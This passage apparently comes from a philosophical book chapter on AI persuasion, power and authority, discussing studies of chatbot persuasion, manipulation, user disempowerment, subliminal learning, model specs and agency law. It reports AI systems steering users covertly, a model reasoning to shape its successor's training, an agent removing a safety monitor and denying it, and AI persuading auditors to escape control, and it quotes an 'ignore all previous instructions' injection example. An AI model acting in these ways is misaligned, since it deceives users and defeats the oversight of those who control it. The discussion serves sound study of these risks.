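*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest trial, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Opinions moved 11.8 points more among people who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o than in the control group. When the researchers contacted some participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

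The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing a model to offer facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the same month, Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that chatbots can also shift voters' preferences.

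Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, later compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

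People can change their opinion about a policy without changing their goals. Someone who comes to support a fuel tax because a chatbot told her it would reduce pollution may have wanted clean air all along.

### Changed choices

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a neutral one did. Dahl's measure, M, was 0.197 for the group as a whole.

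The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. They presumably wanted disarmament already and had never got round to signing anything, so the chatbot changed what they did more than what they wanted.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people talked to a neutral assistant, and others to one with secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful option. In the personal scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the figure was about 60 per cent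 with the manipulative assistant. With the neutral one, it was 28.3 per cent in the paper's results section but 35.8 per cent in its abstract.

Giving the assistant a set of established psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched. Between 76 and 87 per cent of the people the assistant tried to manipulate, depending on the group, thought it was helpful. But the purchases were imaginary, and people may take more care when their own money is at stake.

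An AI system can influence people without raising their opinion of it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers had told the AI in advance which of the six possible rankings to defend. When it fitted its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59.2 per cent of people reconsidered, compared with 35 per cent when it did not, and they moved further towards the ranking it was defending. Yet they didn't rate the AI as detectably more correct or trustworthy, so the tailored arguments moved them without giving it more theoretical authority in their eyes.

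### Changed wants

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closest to measuring a change in people's goals. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder, so some people got a chatbot that joked and confided in them, and others got one that was formal and distant.

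In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, people who had talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended. After four weeks, their intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points higher than among people who had talked to the cold versions. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

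This looks like a small change in what people want. The difference was in what they said they intended to do, and the researchers did not check whether it lasted after the trial ended.

A chatbot can also weaken people's existing goals. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) studies the transcripts of a trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in writing. In the larger of the trial's two samples, the chatbot's users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. A month later, they were exploring a wider range of careers than the people who had only written. The programme's designers had instead wanted to help people commit to a career.

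### A week of conversations with Claude

The people in these trials talked to chatbots because researchers had asked them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic.) They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

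One paper gives the example of a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might ask it to write her public comment because she is short of time, and send one that doesn't reflect her position.

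The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

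The researchers also looked for conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. One was authority projection, in which a user treats Claude's judgement as superior to her own. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Pattern | What a severe case looks like | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
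| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | The user treats Claude as a sovereign or a god | 1 in 175 | 1 in 3,900 |

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

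Anthropic emphasises that these users were not being passively manipulated. They asked Claude things like "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer. A company has an interest in describing its product this way, but the transcripts seem to support it. Sharma and colleagues found that nearly every user in the conversations with value judgement distortion had asked for Claude's verdict.

Users also seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that someone's actions or value judgements had actually become distorted, often because the user expressed regret. Some people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them said afterwards that "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently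 acted on them still gave high ratings. Approval is particularly weak evidence here because the conversation may have helped to produce that approval.

These findings are limited evidence about whether people's goals changed. Value judgement distortion is the closest measure, but the researchers found no confirmed case of it in the main sample. Even a severe rating means only that someone kept asking Claude who was right, and her values may not have changed. Because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they could not compare a user's goals over time. They could also have missed the most complete changes, since someone who had fully adopted new values would have no reason to express regret.

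### How much influence, and whose power?

All of these are cases of influence, as defined at the start. Its size depends on what one measures and when. A single conversation can move opinions by around ten points, but most of the effect disappears within a year. Warm chatbots changed what people wanted by about six points after a month of almost daily use.

People who use chatbots regularly may use them again before the effects fade. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent and useful people thought the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether years of daily use would have much larger effects or whether people would get bored.

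The stock experiment comes close to passing the "reliably and at will" test for power over people's choices, since the researchers could pick any of six rankings and expect people, on average, to move towards it. The researchers are the obvious holders of that power, because they chose the ranking and wrote the instructions.

Lazar thinks that a computer system can also have power of its own. On his account, A very likely has power over B if:

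1. A can substantially affect B.
2. A is able to do otherwise.
3. A is not under the effective control of some other agent.

An AI system doesn't need to be conscious or a moral agent to exercise power over people. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. But a system that only applies rules someone wrote for it may be just a tool, in which case the power belongs to whoever put it in place.

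Chatbots seem to meet the first condition, at least for their users as a group. The second is harder to judge. A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, but this variation could be random, like the roll of a die. The ability to choose between replies according to their likely effects would be more relevant. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a system that did this by generating at least twelve possible replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would persuade the person most. But the researchers had given it the aim of persuading people, so it doesn't clearly meet the third condition.

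There is good evidence that developers have a lot of control over how persuasive a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. Kirk and colleagues could make a model warmer or colder by changing a single number. Developers can also decide which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying the best AI could tilt a contest between two rival campaigns even if both had equal access to it.

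A business that deploys somebody else's model may have less control. The designers of the career chatbot told it not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its turns. They also told it to challenge people gently, which it almost never did, although it kept its replies within the length limit. Nepal and colleagues found the same failures under two different sets of instructions, which suggests that the model caused them rather than the wording. If so, OpenAI was better placed to fix the problem than the people running the programme.

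The chatbot didn't necessarily have the power that its deployers lacked, because it's possible that no one had it. Suppose a chatbot's habits make users less committed to their careers, and neither the developer nor the deployer has noticed. The chatbot influences what those users want, as the friend who inspired Mara did, but it doesn't yet have power under the test. It would have power of its own if it could steer users towards law one month and medicine the next, in pursuit of some aim, without anyone being able to stop it. None of these trials found a chatbot that could do this, but the possibility isn't far-fetched. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that AI systems with the wrong aims could persuade their human auditors. A system that managed this would escape control through persuasion, and so meet Lazar's third condition.

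For now, most of the power seems to belong to developers. They can't predict every reply, but they can change what millions of users are likely to hear. Once a developer learns that its model tends to take over some users' decisions, leaving the model unchanged is also a choice. Deployers, including small ones, can have considerable power too. Extra selection for persuasiveness raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

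### Users who ask for a master

In the severe cases of authority projection, users called Claude "Master", "owner" or "guru". They asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "you know better than me". Some asked it to command or punish them. Fewer than 400 of the 1.5 million conversations were severe cases, but at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases daily.

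Some of these users come close to being under legitimate domination in Weber's sense. They say they submit, and they ask for orders to follow.

There are several reasons for caution. Some of the conversations were role-play, and a person who plays at submission may still do as she likes afterward. Sharma and colleagues also found that users most often gave Claude the role of an expert, mentor or adviser, which sounds more like theoretical authority. Their classifier also flagged conversations in which users made Claude call the user "Master". Transcripts usually end before anyone can find out whether the user carried out an order.

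These users also differ from the followers of Weber's prophets, who believed they had a duty to recognise their leader whether it suited them or not. A user who wants a master can set the terms of her own submission, and if Claude declines to give orders, she can start a new conversation and try again. But Weber did not require people to have sensible reasons for obeying. If a user really treats Claude's orders as valid and reliably carries them out, that is domination in his sense, at least on a very small scale.

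She would be accepting Claude's orders, not Anthropic's. She would probably ignore a letter from the company telling her to go running. But Anthropic can change what Claude tells her, much as an oracle's priests might decide what it says. The priests would then have power over people who had never thought of obeying them.

Most people seem to treat what a chatbot tells them as advice. Akbulut and colleagues describe two experiments on this. In the first, Luettgau and colleagues found that after a twenty-minute conversation, people reported following an AI's advice about their health, careers and relationships. In the second, Landes and colleagues found that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. A soldier who accepts an order as peremptory doesn't need a good justification for it, so the people in the second experiment were apparently still judging the advice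 on its merits.

Changing what people want doesn't by itself make them more willing to obey. The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial made people want more AI companionship and see the AI as more like a friend and less like a tool. Friends can influence each other a great deal without either having authority over the other.

### Is any user bound?

The users who call Claude "Master" could be as mistaken as the runners who obeyed the impostor. A more careful user would make a better case for a binding directive. Suppose Mara asks an AI coach to plan her training. She has checked its record and knows that it makes the right decision more often than she does, and she doesn't mind who chooses her rest days. She also knows that she talks herself out of running when it rains, so she resolves to do what the coach says without reconsidering.

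The AI coach seems to pass Raz's test. Mara does better by following it, she can know this, and she doesn't need to make the decision herself. She has also agreed to follow it. Star and Delmas, who thought a life coach's orders to get up could be binding, would presumably say the same about the AI coach's orders.

Users of such systems can even feel something like a duty. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) had 517 employed adults set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire or without help. Among the 323 people whose results they analysed, those who talked to the coach reported more progress after two weeks than those who had no help. They also felt more accountable for their progress than people in either of the other groups.

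One reply is that Mara's AI coach has only theoretical authority. It knows more than she does about when to rest, and she can treat its plan as evidence, as she does with her doctor's advice. Raz gave a similar reply about the financial expert.

That reply leaves out Mara's weakness of will. She may believe that she ought to run and still need an order to get her out of bed. But the order seems to get its force from her own resolution. She has bound herself, a little like Colin did when he promised to put his son's interests first, though Colin's wife could hold him to his promise and only Mara can hold herself to her resolution.

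Mara can also leave her running team, but until she does, the human coach's orders apply to her even on mornings when she wishes they didn't, and her teammates can complain if she ignores them. With the AI coach, there is no real difference between disobeying an order and suspending the arrangement, because Mara can release herself from the plan for a day just by deciding not to follow it that day.

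Feeling answerable to Leon doesn't change this. A user who spends the fortnight watching television doesn't seem to have wronged anyone. People who filled in the questionnaire, which contained no orders, also made about as much progress as those who talked to Leon.

There is also a practical difficulty, because there is only weak evidence that people do better by following such systems in personal decisions. Sharma and colleagues report that Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit to people's well-being. In the career trial, the people whom the chatbot pressed most often to make a decision ended up the most doubtful. The chatbot may simply have pressed hesitant people more, but the result hardly suggests that they were better off treating its demands as final. Raz's test is probably easier to pass for training plans, where Mara can count her injuries and time her runs.

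The case for the AI coach also depends on the coach serving goals Mara already had. If it had first changed her goals until they fit its plan, its good record would be much weaker evidence that she ought to follow it.

Mara could still acquire a real duty to do what the AI coach tells her. Suppose she has hurt her knee and promises her physiotherapist that she will follow the AI coach's plan exactly for six weeks. She is then bound to rest whenever the AI coach tells her to. If she goes running anyway, she lets down the physiotherapist rather than the AI coach.

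## What does an AI system gain by changing a machine's goals?

Mara's AI coach deals with a person, but AI systems also change the behaviour of other AI systems. Suppose the cellist in Mara's quartet has an AI assistant that writes his emails, and Mara has one that reads hers. If the cellist's assistant writes "Please move Friday's rehearsal to four", Mara's assistant might change her calendar before either musician has seen the message.

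### How one model changes another

The email affects what Mara's assistant does only while it is part of the assistant's input. A model can have a more lasting effect by helping to train another model, either by writing examples for it to learn from or by grading its answers. This is much closer to goal-shaping, because training adjusts the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds to everything, and the change remains when the examples are gone.

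Developers change models' goals on purpose. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that would help with anything. When it gave a harmful answer, a much larger model criticised the answer and rewrote it to fit a "constitution", a written set of principles. The researchers used four constitutions and trained copies of the small model on the rewritten answers. They trained some copies on only 500 of these, all about harassment, along with 500 ordinary helpful answers. Those copies still became safer across many other kinds of harmful request, and they tended to take on their constitution's general outlook. One constitution, called "Subordinate", required the model to let humans set its ultimate goals.

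A model can also pass on a trait to another model through training examples that don't mention it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed up a 2025 discovery by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, trained a "student" model on 10,000 of them, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

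Before training, 8.9 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, with the model's standard opening instructions, the figure was as high as 50.4 per cent. By Dahl's measure, that is:

M = 0.504 − 0.089 = 0.415

Strictly, the comparison should be with a student that learned from a teacher with no favourite animal, because training on numbers can by itself change a student's answers.

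The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues used a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The share of answers mentioning wolves fell to 1 per cent when the addition was very small, and the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead. In the case where the share had reached 50.4 per cent, it dropped to 12.9 per cent when they left out the opening instructions the student had seen in training. They never managed to pass on a liking for dolphins.

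The teacher influenced the student but had no power over it, because the teacher wasn't trying to change anything and couldn't have chosen otherwise. The researchers could choose the animal, but they only partly pass the "reliably and at will" test because their results depended so much on the settings. Nief and colleagues worry that somebody could use the same method to hide an unwanted trait in training data, though they call it an unstable way to do so. Naming wolves more often is at most a very small change in a model's goals.

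### Shaping a successor

A model might also affect its own later versions. In one common kind of training, a model produces answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. A model that took this into account could choose an answer partly for how training on it would change the model.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned in this way unprompted. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, some models describe later versions as their future selves.

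This is closer to power than the teacher's effect on the student, because the model has an aim. But reasoning about how to shape a successor doesn't guarantee success, and the developer can still change the training or discard the result. The developer's own choices may last longer. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence more powerful ones later, even though OpenAI and Anthropic present their current rules as provisional.

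### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of six ranks:

| Rank | What has this rank |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | Other rules from OpenAI, which it can change with messages of its own |
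| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds a product on the model |
| User | Instructions from whoever uses the product |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context alone can override |
| No Authority | The model's own earlier messages, quoted text, and results from tools such as a web search |

For example, one guideline is that OpenAI's models normally avoid swearing, but a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides it.

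OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". According to OpenAI's summary, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work.

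The model is supposed to find every possible instruction and give each one the rank of its source. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranked one, that a later message at the same rank replaces, or that look like mistakes. If a developer sets up a maths tutor to give only hints, a pupil who types "Ignore all previous instructions" should still get only hints. A moral or logical argument from the pupil shouldn't change this either, because the model should not let a lower-ranked message affect how it interprets a higher-ranked rule.

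The first Spec, from 2024, ranked tools last. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes its rule that instructions inside quoted text were to be treated as information rather than followed. By 2025, OpenAI had given tools and quoted text their own rank, "No Authority", but still allowed higher-ranked instructions to delegate authority to them.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is less strict. It names three principals whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but users have some protections that operators can't remove, and Claude should trust an operator less if they ask for something clearly harmful. An email isn't a principal, so Claude should take into account that it contains a request but not treat the request as an order. Mowshowitz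 contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

Anthropic also says that when one copy of Claude hands out work to others, it counts as their operator or user, but what they send back counts only as information. One machine can therefore rank above another for as long as a task lasts.

### The same email twice

Suppose Mara asks her assistant to summarise her inbox, which contains the cellist's email. If the email includes the request to move the rehearsal, the chance that her assistant changes the calendar is 0.30. Without that sentence, the chance is 0.01. So for this request:

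M = 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29

The request has a good deal of influence but no authority under OpenAI's ranking. Mara asked only for a summary, so the assistant would be making a mistake if it moved the rehearsal. Mara then reads the email and tells her assistant, "Do what that email asks." The request now has delegated authority, and the assistant should move the rehearsal.

Mara's instruction gives the email authority whether or not it raises M. With a good assistant, M would rise to nearly 1 after the instruction. If her assistant carried out only 30 per cent of what she told it to do, M would still be 0.29, but the request would have an authority that it lacked before the instruction. If the cellist's assistant learned to word its requests so cleverly that M reached 0.9 without any instruction from Mara, it would gain power over her assistant but no authority.

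"Delegated" may overstate what Mara did. She had read the email and agreed with it, so in effect she gave the instruction herself and used the cellist's words to save typing. If she had instead said, "Do whatever the cellist's emails ask this week," the cellist or his assistant could have given Mara's assistant instructions she had never seen. That would be much more like a normative power, since a new request would count because of who sent it.

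Wider delegation is also riskier. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal web page, which an intruder has altered to include orders to turn off a security check and give outsiders administrative access. The model should stop and ask the user whether she wants this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a similar example from the new version, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. Delegated authority covers only certain matters, like that of Locke's sergeant.

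Mara also can't delegate more authority than she has. If the developer has barred the assistant from sending out contact lists, she can't lift the ban by telling it, "Do what that email asks." OpenAI applies the same principle when a model passes work to other models. Those models must stay within the limits the first model agreed with its user, and must stop when the user says so. Mowshowitz notes that the new version also forbids a model from getting around a restriction by having something else do the job.

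### Is the ranking a rule of recognition?

OpenAI's "levels of authority" have some of the features that Hart and Raz looked for in authority. A developer's instruction is content-independent, because within limits the model should follow it whether it concerns recipes or used cars. It also resembles a pre-emptive reason. If a developer tells a tutoring model not to give away answers, then under OpenAI's rules the model should refuse however many times a pupil pleads. If the instruction were simply weighed against the pleas, enough of them would eventually outweigh it.

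The ranking also resembles Hart's rule of recognition. The request to move the rehearsal counts because Mara adopted it, her instruction counts because the developer's rules leave her free to give it, and the developer's rules count because of the Spec. This chain has the same structure as the one from the Oxfordshire by-law to Parliament. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle difficult cases.

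But a rule of recognition exists in what officials do, not in a document. OpenAI's employees behave a little like Hart's officials. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, a broad group approves the final version, and employees treat training that teaches a model to depart from the Spec as a serious bug. They may well share a rule of recognition for deciding how their models ought to behave.

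It is harder to say whether the models share it. The large model in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment used a written standard to criticise another model's answers, which is roughly what Hart expected of a judge. However, it did so with each of the four constitutions the researchers supplied. A judge who applied French or Japanese law depending on which book she was handed would not seem to have accepted either.

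The Spec also differs from law in when new versions take effect. A new statute binds people from the day it comes into force, however they were brought up. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model should follow only the version it was trained on and ignore later ones. A model trained on that version presumably had no new obligations on 29 October 2026, and would get them only through more training. In this respect the Spec is more like an engineer's specification than a legal code. OpenAI calls it a target, which is usually up to three months ahead of what its models do.

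Hart also thought that a legal system exists only if people generally obey it. OpenAI's models follow the ranking well enough for companies to build products on it, but not perfectly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the new version came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

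### Can a model have reasons or duties?

A directive is meant to be a reason for action, so it can have authority over a model only if a model can have reasons. Current models are good at picking out facts that count in favour of an act. Unlike Quinn's man with the radios, Mara's assistant can explain the point of moving the rehearsal, and it will leave the calendar alone if it learns that the cellist has changed his mind. If responding to facts in this way is enough to have reasons, a model has them. It might also have duties, since Raz defined a duty as a special kind of reason without mentioning feelings.

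However, a system can work out what counts in favour of an act without the act mattering to it. A chess program can show why a move is good, but it's doubtful that the program has any reason to win. Raz's service conception of authority makes this problem worse because it requires a subject who already has reasons. OpenAI tells its models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions. A model that fully complied would have no reasons of its own for an authority to serve, unless some moral reasons apply to anything that can act on them.

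Darwall's view that authority includes a standing to hold people to account also counts against the idea that models are subject to authority. If Mara's assistant sends her bank details to a stranger, she will complain to the company. The company may retrain the model, but that is more like a repair than a punishment.

Some researchers think that AI systems might soon have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) argue in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* that an intelligent, reflective agent with its own projects would at least demand a justification from an authority that interfered with those projects. Such a system would have its own reasons, and it would make sense to ask whether its developer served them.

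We can understand the email example without settling this if we read the Spec as a set of rules for people about who may direct a machine. A family might agree that the car is Mara's on weekdays and that her brother can borrow it if she agrees. These rules give her brother a duty to ask, though the car has no duties. Similarly, "No Authority" could mean that the cellist has no right to use Mara's assistant without her permission. If he hid an instruction in an email to avoid asking her, he would wrong Mara, whatever is true of the assistant. This reading covers most of what the ranking does now, but it leaves open whether a developer could have authority over the model itself.

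### The developer's claim

Developers can train a model to accept their authority, and the model may then say that they are entitled to it. By Williams's critical theory principle, that acceptance counts for nothing if it comes from the same power it is supposed to justify. (Williams was writing about coercion, but a developer's control over what a model learns is, if anything, more complete.)

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal and colleagues show how easily training can produce either answer. They trained copies of the same model on different constitutions. One, called "Subordinate", drew on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave". Another, called "Virtuous", encouraged autonomy and a sense of self-worth. They tested the copies for attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as resisting human monitoring or seeking power.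 The Subordinate copies showed the least of this, while the Virtuous copies showed more of it the more training they had.

If a model's acceptance established its developer's authority, the researchers would have had authority over the Subordinate copies and less, or none, over the Virtuous ones, even though they made both in the same way from the same starting point. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem. It says in its constitution that Claude's endorsement of the document is not strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it helped produce the endorsement.

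Accepting human authority isn't always an improvement, either. The Subordinate copies were also the easiest for users to misuse, for instance to get help with illegal acts, because they had learned to defer to people in general, including those who want to do harm. This is a good argument for ranking instructions by who gives them, but not for putting any particular company at the top.

Ownership doesn't explain why the developer has the highest authority over a model. Property rights hold against other people, which is why a rival company can't copy a private model or retrain it without permission. They don't give an owner authority over the thing owned, just as Mara has no authority over her violin. Ownership also becomes a worse argument for the developer's authority as models become more like subjects. If a model could have duties and interests, owning it would start to look like owning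 a person, and few people now think that a slave has a duty to obey because someone has bought him.

Making a model doesn't by itself give its maker lasting authority over it either. If it did, Mistral, the French company that released the model from which Del Pinal and colleagues trained their smaller ones, would still be in charge of the copies in Massachusetts, even though it had let anyone modify the original. If changing a model's goals were enough, authority would have passed to the researchers and would pass again to the next person who retrained a copy.

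Responsibility is a better basis for authority, as it was for Mara's father when she was small. Anthropic gives a similar reason for having the final say over Claude's safety. It points out that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and it doesn't claim to be especially wise. Someone has to answer for what a model does to other people, and it would be unfair to hold a company responsible for a system it wasn't allowed to correct.

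This argument makes the developer's claim depend partly on law, so a change in the law could move some of the control to someone else, such as a regulator. It also limits the claim, because a company responsible for preventing harm needs to be able to stop and correct its model but doesn't need the model's help in doing harm. Anthropic's constitution sets roughly the same limit. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks, but it should not resist being corrected or shut down.

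OpenAI has a different argument for having its models follow instructions. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a huge number of people. The new Spec extends this to a model's own judgement. A model may warn a user that she could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is a reasonable argument for leaving choices to users, but it concerns what the company owes them and doesn't show that a model owes the company anything.

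Viehoff's account of authority, which starts from the value of controlling others by one's say-so, comes closer to showing that. It is clearly valuable for people to be able to stop a powerful AI system by telling it to. If a model can have reasons, it has a good reason to let that instruction control what it does, even when it is sure it knows better. If it can't, the instruction is an off switch, and the developer owes it to other people to make sure the switch works.

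## Can an AI system be given authority, or govern without it?

A tax inspector can give strangers duties on her first morning at work, before she has shown any wisdom or persuaded anyone. Her authority comes from a statute and a letter of appointment. An AI system might get authority in the same way, even if it could never earn it. People have already begun to give software jobs that used to need someone with authority.

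### Acting for someone else

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and company directors. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the standard American definition. An agency arises when two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under her control. The agent can then change the principal's legal position. If Mara sends a friend to buy her a bow and he signs the contract in her name, she owes the shop the money.

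This is authority to act for someone rather than authority over someone. The friend can't order the shop to sell the bow. He can give Mara a duty to pay, but only because she gave him the normative power to do so.

An agent has actual authority to do whatever the principal has told it to do, and whatever else it reasonably believes she wants. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant can send it by FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or ordinary post for $75. He probably has authority to choose FedEx, because the boss said the document was urgent and didn't mention cost, but he presumably has no authority to hire a helicopter.

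AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, need similar judgement. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) takes the example of a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise it. A human agent would have to work out what the principal wanted, and sometimes ask her. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be unsure about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. He also suggests holding them to a human agent's duty of loyalty, under which an agent may not exploit gaps in the instructions to benefit himself or a third party. An assistant that booked Mara into worse hotels because they paid its maker a commission would breach this duty.

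Desai and Riedl doubt that software can be an agent in the legal sense. It can't consent to act for anyone, and the prospect of paying damages won't make it more careful. They would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For example, a shop's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, can reject any order above a certain amount. That restrains an AI agent more firmly than the fear of a lawsuit restrains a human agent, but only if the AI agent has to use the interface. OpenAI's Operator, which Kolt describes, instead clicked and typed on ordinary web pages, so a shop might not have known that it was dealing with software.

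Even if software can't be a legal agent, Mara may have to pay for what her assistant buys, since she chose to let it spend her money. She is much like someone who signs an order form and lets another person fill in the quantities. She holds the normative power, and the software determines the details of how she uses it.

### When other people rely on the agent

An agent can also bind a principal without actual authority. Apparent authority exists when the other party reasonably believes that the agent has permission, and the principal's own words or behaviour produced that belief. Suppose Mara has paid for everything her assistant ordered from a music shop for two years. She tells it to stop but doesn't tell the shop, and it orders another £300 worth of strings. If the law treated the assistant as an agent, the shop could argue that Mara's payments had led it to trust the assistant. The assistant's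 assurance that it had permission would not be enough.

Here, unusually, people's beliefs help to create a power, but only when the principal is responsible for those beliefs. The impostor who coached Mara's team had forged his letter, so the club hadn't misled anyone and probably wouldn't have to pay for kit he ordered in its name. If the club had put his photograph on its website, it might have to pay.

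A Canadian tribunal dealt with a related problem in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, contrary to the airline's rules, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and the tribunal rejected the argument. It found the airline negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can have apparent authority.

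### Official decisions that no official makes

Statutes usually give a public official's powers to a particular office, so it matters a good deal whether the officeholder has decided anything.

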